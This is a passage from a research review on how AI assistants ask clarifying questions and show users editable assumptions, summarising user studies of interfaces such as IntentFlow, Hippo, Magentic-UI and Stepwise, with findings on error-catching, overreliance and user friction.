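In most of these experiments, a language model played the user. CIGAsk gave its simulated user a note of what the request really meant and told it to reply in under 20 words, give only the detail the model asked for, and push back if the question was vague. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user strict too, because if it volunteered everything, a model would be rewarded for asking any question. These rules make sense for training, but they produce a user who is always available, understands every question and never loses patience.

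The quality of the simulated user's replies affects what the model learns. When Li and colleagues used a much smaller model instead of GPT-4o to simulate the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The assistant trained on those replies asked clarifying questions about 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, because asking had become less useful. Conversely, in a real product, an assistant trained only on perfect replies may overestimate what a busy person will tell it.

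Simulated users also have a definite goal. CIGAsk needs a correct answer to calculate its reward, and Deng and colleagues' method needs a true goal. The manager hasn't decided how much editing she wants, so neither formula can be applied to her request. Training on requests like hers might teach an assistant to press for an answer when it should show her two versions. CLEAT could in principle reward whatever leads to a better report, but it has to restart the same conversation several times, and a real person would remember the previous attempts.

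In one trial with real people, Qian and colleagues recruited undergraduates to answer questions from four models about the IN3 instructions. One was Mistral-Interact, a small model they had trained on conversations in which GPT-4 played both sides. It judged correctly whether to ask in 85% of cases, again below the 88% for always asking, and asked about 72% of the most important missing details. GPT-4 judged correctly in 82% of cases and asked about 75% of those details. Mistral-Interact usually asked about one detail at a time and suggested possible answers for 84% of the details it asked about, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

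So a model trained on simulated conversations can question real people about as well as a much larger one. But the students had agreed to take part and were answering questions about benchmark instructions, so the trial is weak evidence of how someone would respond in the middle of their own work. Kim and colleagues went further in their study with 75 people, described earlier, and tested whether a trained model helped people finish a task.

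## In what forms can assumptions be shown and edited?

Even a well-trained model asks about only a few details, and the user never sees its guesses about the rest. A display can show many guesses at once and let the user change them. Its designers have to decide what it shows, when it appears, how the user edits it, and how those edits get into the finished work.

### What to show

The manager's assistant could show her its understanding of the goal, the constraints it will respect, the steps it plans to take, or its confidence in each guess. Each form exposes different mistakes. For example, a list of steps may not reveal an assumption about the figures.

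*IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers on interfaces for generative AI and found that only six showed users how the system had interpreted what they wanted. Fourteen broke a vague request into parts, and twelve let users explore a range of possible outputs.

People who see an agent's assumptions may well want to change them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), three participants disagreed with assumptions an agent had listed, and three asked to be able to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. When the agent listed few assumptions or none, two participants suspected that it had left something out.

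A complete list would make the important entries hard to find. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) suggest ordering entries by uncertainty multiplied by consequences. With invented numbers, a greeting the assistant is very unsure about might score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while recipients it is fairly sure about might score 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the recipients would come first. They haven't tested the rule, and they add that users should be able to inspect any entry, however low its score.

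### When to show it

An interface can show what the assistant assumes before the user sends a request. Foo, Aslan and Mayer (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating In-Situ Assistive Features to Anticipate Text-Based Responses*, built two simple chatbots, one for booking a restaurant table and one for talking about feelings. As the user typed, a bubble above the text box showed the intent the chatbot had detected, and the interface highlighted the keywords it had recognised. A box below suggested what to write. A second copy of the chatbot interpreted the unfinished message so that drafts didn't affect the real conversation.

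Thirty people tried both chatbots with this display and with a set of ready-made replies to click. With the booking chatbot, 90% said the display changed how they wrote. One participant described rewriting an answer before sending it. But people rated the ready-made replies higher for trust, ease of use and usefulness. The conversations followed only a few paths, so a button usually covered what someone needed to say. Some people still complained that the buttons made them pick replies that didn't fit. Buttons would cover much less of what people need to say in an open-ended request.

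Three participants clicked the bubble, expecting it to do something. They could see what the chatbot had understood, but could correct it only by rewording their message.

Other systems show assumptions while the AI is working. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Its prototype, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text into a tree, with broad topics branching into details. Users can edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, or add new parts.

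GPT-4o also marks places where the user's knowledge would help. For example, if the reasoning about a spring holiday assumes a small budget, Hippo can stop there and ask. An early version stopped at every point in the tree, which took too much attention. The later version therefore stops only at the marked places and skips questions that nearly repeat earlier ones.

In the study, 16 people used Hippo and a plain version that showed the reasoning as ordinary editable text. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money. These are their average ratings out of 7:

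| Statement | Plain text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |

The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant. Both versions let people edit, so something else must explain the higher rating for control, probably the layout and the stops. Everyone responded when Hippo stopped to ask, but people rarely changed anything otherwise. With the plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An edit button on every line may therefore not help much unless the display also shows which lines are worth checking.

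The awareness ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants rated their own awareness and Pang and colleagues didn't test whether they noticed a wrong assumption. Influencing the reasoning could also make people less careful. Seven participants said they read the final answer more cautiously with Hippo, but another seven said they read it less cautiously, including one who trusted the answer to match their feedback.

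A long task gives the user more chances to step in. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for data analyses in which an agent follows several lines of inquiry at once. The user can mark a finding to focus on, ignore or elaborate, and can pause, modify or end one line of inquiry.

Two other data-analysis tools also differ in when they show assumptions. Stepwise shows editable assumptions at each step, while Phasewise shows them together in an early phase. Magentic-UI, an interface for web agents, lets users edit a plan before the agent starts.

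Assumptions can also appear alongside the finished work. This suits an edit to the report, because the manager can compare the assumption "light corrections" with the actual changes. But she needs to see the assumed recipients before the email goes out.

### Text, sliders and choices

The simplest way to change an assumption is to type a new one. Typing allows any correction, but the user has to know what to write. A slider suits a matter of degree, such as the amount of editing. When there are a few distinct answers with no sensible midpoint, such as sending to six people in finance or to a mailing list of forty, a choice between options works better.

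Kim and colleagues combined all three in IntentFlow, a writing assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. It works like this:

1. The user types a request, such as one for a short article on photosynthesis.
2. A model extracts the goal, which consists of a topic, a domain and a task.
3. It lists more specific intents, such as keeping the article concise. The list can include requirements the user never mentioned but the task seems to need.
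4. It turns some intents into controls. Length becomes a slider, the focus of the article a set of buttons, and tone a group of tags. The model chooses the type of control and its starting value, and hovering over a setting brings up a description of its effect.
5. Another model writes the article from the goal, the intents and the settings.
6. A further step links each intent and setting to the passages that reflect it. When the user hovers over an intent, those passages light up.
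7. The user changes the list or the controls and gets a new version. They can pin entries to keep them, compare versions, or return to an earlier one along with its settings.

In this form, the manager's request might become:

> Goal: get the quarterly report ready for the team
>
> Amount of editing: 1 – [2] – 3 – 4 – 5 (from light corrections to a full rewrite)
>
> Tone of the email: #brief #friendly + add a tag
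>
> Recipients: (x) finance, 6 people mailing list, 40 people
>
> Requirements: leave all figures unchanged (edit, delete, keep)

She could move the slider to 4, look at the new version and go back if she preferred the old one. This would also help if she hadn't decided how much editing she wanted, because she could compare a sample of each level.

Before the main study, 60 people checked the lists, controls and links that IntentFlow produced for 12 requests. They approved the completeness of the lists in 95% of their answers, the accuracy of the links in 94%, and the controls in about 87%. Some people couldn't tell how formal a 4 on the formality slider was, because this test left out the descriptions. The checkers hadn't written the requests, so they could judge whether a list looked reasonable but could miss wrong guesses about what the writer wanted.

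For the main study, 12 people with writing experience spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks. They used IntentFlow for one and an ordinary chat interface, with the same model writing the text, for the other. One task was a social media post explaining a scientific idea, and the other was an email applying for a job as a personal secretary. These are the average numbers of actions per person:

| Action | Chat | IntentFlow |
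|---|---|---|
| Add a new intent | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjust an intent | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Restate an intent the system got wrong | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Delete an intent | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Return to an earlier version | 3.42 | 0.92 |

Every difference except the first was statistically significant. Leaving out returns to earlier versions, people gave about ten instructions with either system, so IntentFlow didn't reduce the amount of steering. But much of the steering in the chat interface consisted of complaints that the output had ignored something the user had already said, while IntentFlow users mostly fine-tuned what they had asked for. Chat users usually went back to earlier versions to undo damage, such as when a request to change one part had changed the whole text, while IntentFlow users often went back to compare alternatives.

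Part of the shift may come from how the study counted actions. IntentFlow automatically recorded a moved slider as an adjustment, whereas people labelled their own chat messages. If someone asked for a short post, got a long one and dragged the length slider down, the study would have counted an adjustment. In the chat, the same person might have labelled their request for a shorter post a correction. This difference in counting doesn't affect the drop in returns to earlier versions.

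Participants also rated IntentFlow higher for how well the output matched their intended direction (5.67 out of 7, against 3.83). Nobody else graded the texts, and participants weren't allowed to edit them by hand, though in ordinary work hand editing might be quicker than using any slider. The study compared having all of IntentFlow's features with having none, so it can't show how much the visible list, the controls, the links or the saved versions each helped.

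The final paper appeared at DIS 2026, a design conference. On its project page, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) report the same averages for corrections and adjustments, and a total workload score of 15.67 with IntentFlow and 19.67 with chat. The most common pattern was one adjustment followed directly by another, which made up 24.5% of transitions between actions according to the project page and 20.7% according to the January 2026 version of the paper.

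As the lists grew, people struggled to remember what was on them, and entries began to conflict. For example, a user might ask for no jargon and later want an idea explained in technical terms. IntentFlow users had to find and resolve these conflicts themselves.

Controls that a model invents for each request can also be unpredictable. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) describes a long-standing tension between making controls relevant to the task and keeping them predictable. The manager might find an editing slider this quarter and a set of tags instead next quarter. A tag on its own is a smaller control. In *Intent Tagging*, Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues (2025) explored steering a generative model with short, separate prompts of this kind instead of a single long one.

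### How a change reaches the work

When a user moves a slider in IntentFlow, the new setting becomes part of the instructions for a new draft. Hippo replaces the model's original reasoning with the user's edited version, and the model writes a new answer from there. Both systems still rely on a language model to follow the change. Alternatively, the model can write its interpretation in a fixed format that ordinary software then carries out.

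*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, April 2026) tried this with what-if questions about business data. An analyst might ask what happens to profit if marketing spending rises by 15% in the US and falls by 10% in Europe. The system answers with a chart and controls for trying other values.

Three models first wrote the code for such interfaces directly. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of attempts produced no working interface, and 36% to 82% of the working interfaces got at least one part of the question wrong. In one case, GPT-5 produced a complete set of sliders and charts that showed a sales target of $950,000 as unreachable, although a correct analysis predicted sales of about $1.25 million. The mistake was visible only in the code.

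In this alternative, the model writes a *specification*, a short structured description of the analysis. It lists the result of interest, the part of the data to use, the inputs to change, any limits, and the goal. A conventional program then builds the interface from the specification, and the same specification always produces the same interface. If the question was about promotional emails and the specification omits email type, a reader can spot the gap without reading code.

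GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote specifications for 405 questions. Of the 1,215 specifications, 52.42% were correct at first and 80.42% after repair. For each repair, human coders identified the kind of error, then the model that had written the specification corrected it using a description of that error and examples of how to fix it. Two coders then compared the result with the known correct interpretation.

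The second figure therefore doesn't measure how well models fix their own mistakes. Models were right 64% of the time when judging whether a specification contained an error, and they were poor at identifying the kind of error. The researchers had also corrected the models' classification of some questions before the specifications were written, so even the first figure includes some human help. Models sometimes introduced new errors by altering one entry while fixing another.

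Nearly half the specifications were wrong at first, so writing one doesn't ensure that a model interprets the question correctly. But someone can find each mistake in the written specification. Of the 578 faulty specifications, 520 would still have produced a plausible interface. One question asked for the most predictive factors, but a minus sign in the specification made the interface list the least predictive ones. Gathani and colleagues haven't tested whether ordinary users would catch such an error.

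A specification for the manager's request might read:

> file: quarterly_report_draft_2
>
> editing: light
>
> figures: unchanged
>
> recipients: finance_team (6)
>
> send: no, save as draft

Ordinary software could enforce most of this. It could compare the figures before and after the edit and reject any version that changed one. It could also fill in the six addresses and deny the assistant permission to send. But "light" has no fixed definition that a program could check, so the language model would still have to interpret that entry. This form gives her firmer control over the constraints than IntentFlow's does, but less help deciding how much editing she wants.

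One correction can also affect several entries. If the manager changes the file to the first draft, the assistant may have to choose different figures to protect and write a different covering email. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) addresses the same problem in food records by letting users say what is wrong in plain words and having the system update the linked entries. It recommends letting users inspect all the changes before accepting them, and keeping direct editing for when they know the exact value.

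Corrections are harder to carry through a long conversation, where an early assumption may have shaped many later answers. In November 2026, Conklin and North proposed an *assumption ledger*, a running list of the claims that later exchanges reuse. A user could see where each claim came from, endorse it, dispute it or ask for clarification. The ledger would separate what the user had committed to from what the model had inferred. For example, it might list "Leave the figures unchanged" as the manager's instruction and "the team means finance" as the assistant's guess. If two entries seemed to conflict, the system would ask the user before changing either.

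Conklin and North propose the ledger but have no results on whether it helps. Their prototype lets people view and navigate a conversation's history, but doesn't yet feed edits back to the model. They point out that changing a display does not by itself change what the model computes. Deleting an entry may not be enough either, because an earlier answer or summary may repeat the same claim. If the manager deleted "the team means finance", the assistant could pick it up again from a draft email that begins "Dear finance colleagues".

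## Do people correct more mistakes when they can see the assumptions?

A user has to notice a mistake before correcting it can affect the rest of a conversation. Suppose the manager's assistant displays "Recipients: mailing list (40 people)" when she meant the six people in finance. The display might make her feel more in control, and she might find the mistake sooner than by reading a draft email. But these benefits don't help much if she overlooks such mistakes as often as before.

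There is only weak evidence that people catch more errors when they can see an assistant's assumptions. In one small experiment, people caught the same number of errors in an agent's work with or without a list of its assumptions. There is some evidence that such a list helps people find errors faster, and people usually feel more in control when they can edit the assumptions.

### Feeling in control

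People who analyse data with a chatbot often have to read its code to find out what it assumed. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, watched 15 people use a chatbot this way and found that 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption. They then built the two tools mentioned earlier, Stepwise and Phasewise, so that users could edit the assumptions directly. Stepwise shows assumptions and then code for one small step at a time. Phasewise covers the whole task at once, showing assumptions, then a plan, then code.

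Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python tried both tools and a chat version. Each person did six tasks, two per tool. The team chose the tasks and altered some of the data so that the AI would fail without help, and confirmed this by running every task ten times on each tool. Each task contained two flaws. For example, when asked for the ten best-paid remote positions at US companies, the AI didn't clean up the country codes or use the column that showed which jobs were remote.

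The researchers told participants that their job was to find and fix the AI's mistakes. If a participant said a task was finished when a flaw remained, a researcher gave them a hint.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed for missed flaws | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time for completed tasks | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

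With the editable tools, people felt significantly more in control and found it easier to check the AI's work and to step in when it went wrong, but they didn't rate themselves as more successful. The differences in hints and times weren't statistically significant, and too few people failed to finish for a useful comparison of completion rates. The hint data may also make Stepwise look slightly better than it was, because the team recorded hints only for completed tasks and Stepwise had the most incomplete ones.

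If each hint stands for one missed flaw, people caught more than 80% of the flaws without a hint, whichever tool they used. But they were experienced programmers who could read the code and knew they were looking for mistakes. The manager has less reason to be suspicious, because her assistant usually gets things right.

The chat version also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them, so the experiment is better evidence about editing than about visibility. Even the effect of editing is hard to isolate, because the other two tools also let people change the code and ask questions in a side panel. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical." Being able to change an assumption may encourage people to question it, but there were too few hints to show whether this led them to miss fewer flaws.

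### Mistakes people noticed but left alone

Some participants saw something they wanted to change but decided against changing it. In both tools, the AI generated each part from everything above it, so when a user changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything below and dropped any edits the user had made there.

If someone corrects the code in the fourth step and then notices a wrong assumption in the first, fixing the assumption would erase the correction to the code. One participant didn't know this and lost their edits, and another worried about having to reread everything after each small change. The tools kept the old version in a separate tab, but people who wanted both changes had to redo one of them. Some also avoided editing a later part in a way that contradicted an earlier one, because the tools didn't update the earlier part to match.

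The catch rate counts mistakes that users both notice and correct, so a design like this can lower it even if everyone reads the display carefully. The manager might spend ten minutes polishing the summary of her report and then see "Edit: light corrections" on the list. If changing it to "rewrite" would overwrite her summary, she might well leave it as it is. One participant suggested the tool should highlight the parts an edit would invalidate instead of regenerating them all.

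### Finding errors faster

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* looks more directly at whether people miss errors. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, the web agent whose plans users can edit. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

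A list could bring assumptions like these to the user's attention. For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were right. They identified 65% of the wrong answers with the checklist and assumptions, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart.

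This result only tentatively supports showing assumptions, because each summary came with its own set of tasks, and the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer on the checklist, averaging 525 seconds, compared with about 390 for the other two summaries.

In the final study, the researchers fixed the problem with the tasks. Twelve new participants each judged four answers in a copy of the ordinary interface and four in a new one, and the researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface. Half the answers were wrong. The new interface displayed the requirements and assumptions next to the agent's full record of its work, with links from each entry to the evidence. In a task involving dogs, for example, it showed that the agent had chosen the most common breed when others were possible. Participants had about five minutes per answer and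 could search the web.

The study reports its results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The formula is:

> g = (average with new interface − average with ordinary interface) / standard deviation × correction

The standard deviation measures how much individual results typically vary. The correction is slightly below 1 to compensate for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect.

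When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62, then multiplying by a correction of 0.97, gives a standardised difference of −0.65, where a negative value means the new interface was faster. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, extends slightly past zero to 0.12, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

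For accuracy, g was only 0.18. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, or 37 and 35 out of 48. The percentages and average ratings in the paper also make it possible to work out how many errors people caught:

| | Ordinary interface | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
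| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. They caught 54% of the wrong ones with either interface.

This only approximates the catch rate for wrong assumptions, because an answer could be wrong for a reason that wasn't on the list. The researchers wrote the entries by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick next to that requirement. Participants also couldn't edit the list. Many used the browser to do the task themselves. Few people would go to that trouble in ordinary use, so this may have hidden a benefit that the list would normally have.

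Still, the result complicates the earlier calculation, in which displaying a guess was worthwhile only if users caught more than 30% of the wrong ones, because that calculation assumed nobody would catch a mistake without the display. Here people caught more than half the errors without the list, and seeing it didn't help them catch more. A designer therefore needs to know how many more mistakes people catch with a display than without one.

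### How a sensible list can reassure people

The largest effect in the final study was on confidence. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one, an effect size (g) of 0.85. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.01 to 1.88, and probably understates the uncertainty because it treats the 22 judgements as if each came from a different person, when only 12 people took part.

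Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. People accepted 11 wrong answers with each interface, so the study doesn't show that the list made overreliance more common. It does suggest that people who saw the list had fewer doubts about the wrong answers they accepted. Doubt can lead people to check an answer. If the manager feels uneasy about her report, she may open it and check the total herself, but after reading a tidy list of assumptions, she might decide she doesn't need to.

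One participant judged the result correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But an assumption can make sense and still be wrong. For example, Finance is a reasonable reading of "the team" even if the manager meant the whole mailing list. It is easier for her to check whether an assumption is sensible than whether it matches what she wants. However, a capable assistant's mistakes are likely to look sensible, so the easier check will miss them.

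The researchers think the green ticks may also have raised confidence. A display can avoid that problem by marking an assumption such as "the team means finance" as a guess, without a symbol that suggests someone has checked it.

### Editing a plan before the agent acts

People were just as easily persuaded by plausible plans in a much larger experiment. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model even then, and acted in a simulation. Three of its plans were flawed and three were correct.

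The experiment varied two kinds of involvement. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and others had to accept it as it was. Some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, and others just saw the result. That made four groups of about 60 people each. The table shows how often each group ended up with the correct result:

| Task | First plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
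|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The overall averages didn't differ significantly, but three tasks show what editing can and can't do. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, as the tutorial had taught them, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result.

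The alarm task began with a correct plan, and editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. Users who can correct mistakes can also introduce new ones, so an experiment that counts only the mistakes they fix will overstate the benefit of editing.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose from 3–6% to more than 20%. Most attempts still failed, but this was the only task where checking actions clearly helped. This may be because a particular itinerary is easier to compare with a request than a general step such as "select an itinerary". If so, the manager would be more likely to notice a mistake in a list of names than in an entry that says "Recipients: the team".

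He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. Of those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. People who could edit were no better at telling good plans from bad, although they felt less confident about the plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

In one experiment, the list of requirements and assumptions made people more confident in an agent's finished work. In the other, the chance to edit a plan made them less confident. People did not get better at judging what was wrong in either experiment.

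A flawed plan is also different from a wrong guess about what somebody wants. The currency plan had the right goal, but in a format the agent couldn't carry out, and a user without technical knowledge might find that harder to spot than the wrong recipients. Current models would probably write better plans, so users would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to damage a correct plan.

### Making people think about an assumption

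If people accept a sensible plan without checking it, an interface could require them to examine it before they continue. Psychologists and designers call such a requirement a *cognitive forcing function*. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such functions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and rearranging the minutes of a council meeting.

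Three of the plans contained a planted flaw: an incorrect step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The draft followed the plan, so the flaw affected both. Participants first read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

- 60 people just clicked "Proceed"
- 45 people chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a few options or by writing their own answer
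- 50 people chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed
- 59 people did both exercises, starting with the assumptions

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. If someone accepted a flawed plan or draft, the researchers counted it as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the group that thought about assumptions and highest in the group that thought about what might happen, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the result supports asking about assumptions over asking "what if?" but doesn't establish that either is better than asking nothing.

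People given an exercise in thinking about assumptions changed their ratings significantly more often than people given no exercise. That shows the exercise made some of them reconsider, but the measure counted changes from right judgements to wrong ones as well as corrections.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, contradicts the simpler comparison in two ways. In the simpler comparison, the assumptions group was the most accurate of the four, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the group with no exercise. People also appeared more accurate when the plan was flawed, where the simpler comparison had shown them to be less accurate. The analysis may have accidentally swapped accurate and inaccurate judgements, which could explain both reversals, but the main text doesn't address them.

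Participants' impressions were a poor guide to what worked. Those who did both exercises rated them significantly more helpful than those who did only one, but doing both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. The control ratings for Stepwise and Phasewise may be a similarly poor guide, as may people's impressions in the IntentFlow study, where they felt the output was closer to what they wanted but had no planted mistakes to find.

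Interviews with 12 other people show how the exercise helps when it works. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. A question about assumptions sent them back to a step in the plan, and they realised that it relied on information the AI didn't have. The manager can glance at a display that reads "Figures: leave unchanged" and press send, but the question "What did the assistant assume about the figures?" would at least make her look for the answer.

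### Could these experiments have detected a difference?

A small experiment can miss a real improvement. In the final Magentic-UI study, people judged 24 wrong answers with each interface and caught 54%. If the list of assumptions raised that to 74%, the improvement would be well worth having, but by a standard calculation an experiment would need about 86 separate judgements of wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a rise of ten percentage points, it would need about 375. The study shows that the list didn't have an enormous effect on those tasks, but doesn't rule out a useful one.

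Kazemitabaar and colleagues had more flaws to count, 72 for each tool, but people using chat already caught about 82% of them. The experiment was likely to detect only an increase to about 96% or more. It was much better suited to comparing how the tools felt to use, which was its main purpose.

The other two studies had a better chance of finding an effect on errors. He and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 244 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. They had 248 and found no improvement in how well people judged plans. Ghosh and colleagues had 135 judgements of flawed plans from the assumptions group and 180 from the group with no exercise. If people let through about half the flaws, that is enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, but slightly too few after accounting for several judgements coming from the same person.

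In both of these larger experiments, everyone saw a plan, and the researchers varied what people could do with it. Neither experiment compared people who could see an assistant's assumptions with people who couldn't. Only the final Magentic-UI study compared work with and without a list of assumptions, and it was one of the smallest studies.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) summarises a more encouraging earlier result from tools that turn ordinary questions into database queries. In a trial with 30 people, a tool called SQLucid explained each query in plain language, highlighted how the explanation matched the query, and let users edit it directly. People completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with a tool that showed the result of each part of the query on sample data, and 56% with one that asked users to confirm the parts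 it was unsure about. They were also most confident when using SQLucid.

Like explanatory debugging, SQLucid let people change the system's reasoning and see how the change affected the result. Participants in the final Magentic-UI study could only read the list. That may be why SQLucid did better, but the tools in its trial differed in several other ways, and all of them gave users some way to check the query.

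In another experiment from the same review, Ning and colleagues gave people a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a dialogue to help them repair faulty queries. None of the three significantly improved accuracy or speed compared with simply editing the query, although people liked the step-by-step explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng note that the faulty queries were harder than in earlier work and that the tools did little to help people check their own repairs. Similarly, if the manager changes "light corrections" to "rewrite", she needs to see what the assistant did with the change, or she may replace one mistake with another.

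Researchers could test this more directly with the manager's assistant by planting wrong entries in an editable list of assumptions. One group would see the list, and another would get the same work without it. The researchers would then count how many planted mistakes each group corrected and how many correct details it changed for the worse, as happened with the alarm.

In the experiments described here, the researchers supplied the tasks they scored, often from existing benchmarks, so participants had to check the AI's work against someone else's instructions. Ideally, participants would bring their own requests. A manager who asks an AI to message certain colleagues knows which ones she means without looking it up, and might spot the wrong recipients at once.

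## What does checking assumptions cost the user?

Even if the manager would spot the wrong recipients at once, she still has to stop and look. The earlier calculation subtracted a fixed amount for each question or display, but this effort, called *friction*, has several parts. She has to read what the assistant shows her, which takes longer if the list is long. She has to break off from other work and find her place again afterwards. She also has to decide, which is easy for "Finance, or the whole mailing list?" and harder for "How thoroughly should I edit?" If she has to approve something every few minutes and it is nearly always fine, she may start approving without reading, which saves her time but means the check no longer protects her. Psychologists call this *habituation*.

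### How many questions people will answer

Users can answer a simple question in a few seconds. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, paid 101 people to find assigned products in an online catalogue by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about each product. They took six or seven seconds per question on average, and answered about 11 questions per product with one version of the system and 21 with the other.

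The two versions handled wrong answers differently. Participants had just read a description of the product, but 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted it. One version replaced wrong answers with the correct ones. The other used whatever people had said, so a mistake could lead to less useful questions. These are the reasons people gave for stopping:

| Reason for stopping | Wrong answers replaced | Answers used as given |
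|---|---|---|
| Found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Got tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

A question that people can't answer reliably takes up more of their time than the seconds they spend answering it, because a wrong answer can lead to more questions. People also take longer to decide when they don't know the answer. In the version that replaced wrong answers, they took 10.8 seconds on average to answer "not sure", compared with 6.6 seconds to answer correctly.

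### Good questions and poor ones

People seem most willing to answer when a question separates things they might have meant. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes research on question-and-answer websites such as StackExchange, where most clarifying questions were of this kind and the original poster was very likely to reply.

A poor question can be worse than none. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out web searches, such as finding out about Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday. A good question for that search was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Some people saw no questions, some saw a question with every search, and others saw only questions of one quality.

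| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Time per task | Relevant results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 2.2 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 3.0 |
| One with every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 109 seconds | 2.5 |

People who saw only good questions spent longer on the task than people who saw none, but they found more and were more satisfied. When every search came with a question, satisfaction was no higher than with no questions. When a good question followed a poor one, satisfaction was 3.04, barely above the 2.97 for two poor ones. Ratings varied a lot from person to person, and the researchers mark none of the differences in satisfaction as statistically significant.

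*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, also found that good questions helped and poor ones did harm. But it found that middling questions were harmful as well, whereas people in the smaller study who saw only middling questions gave a rating of 3.63. A designer therefore can't assume that a middling question is harmless.

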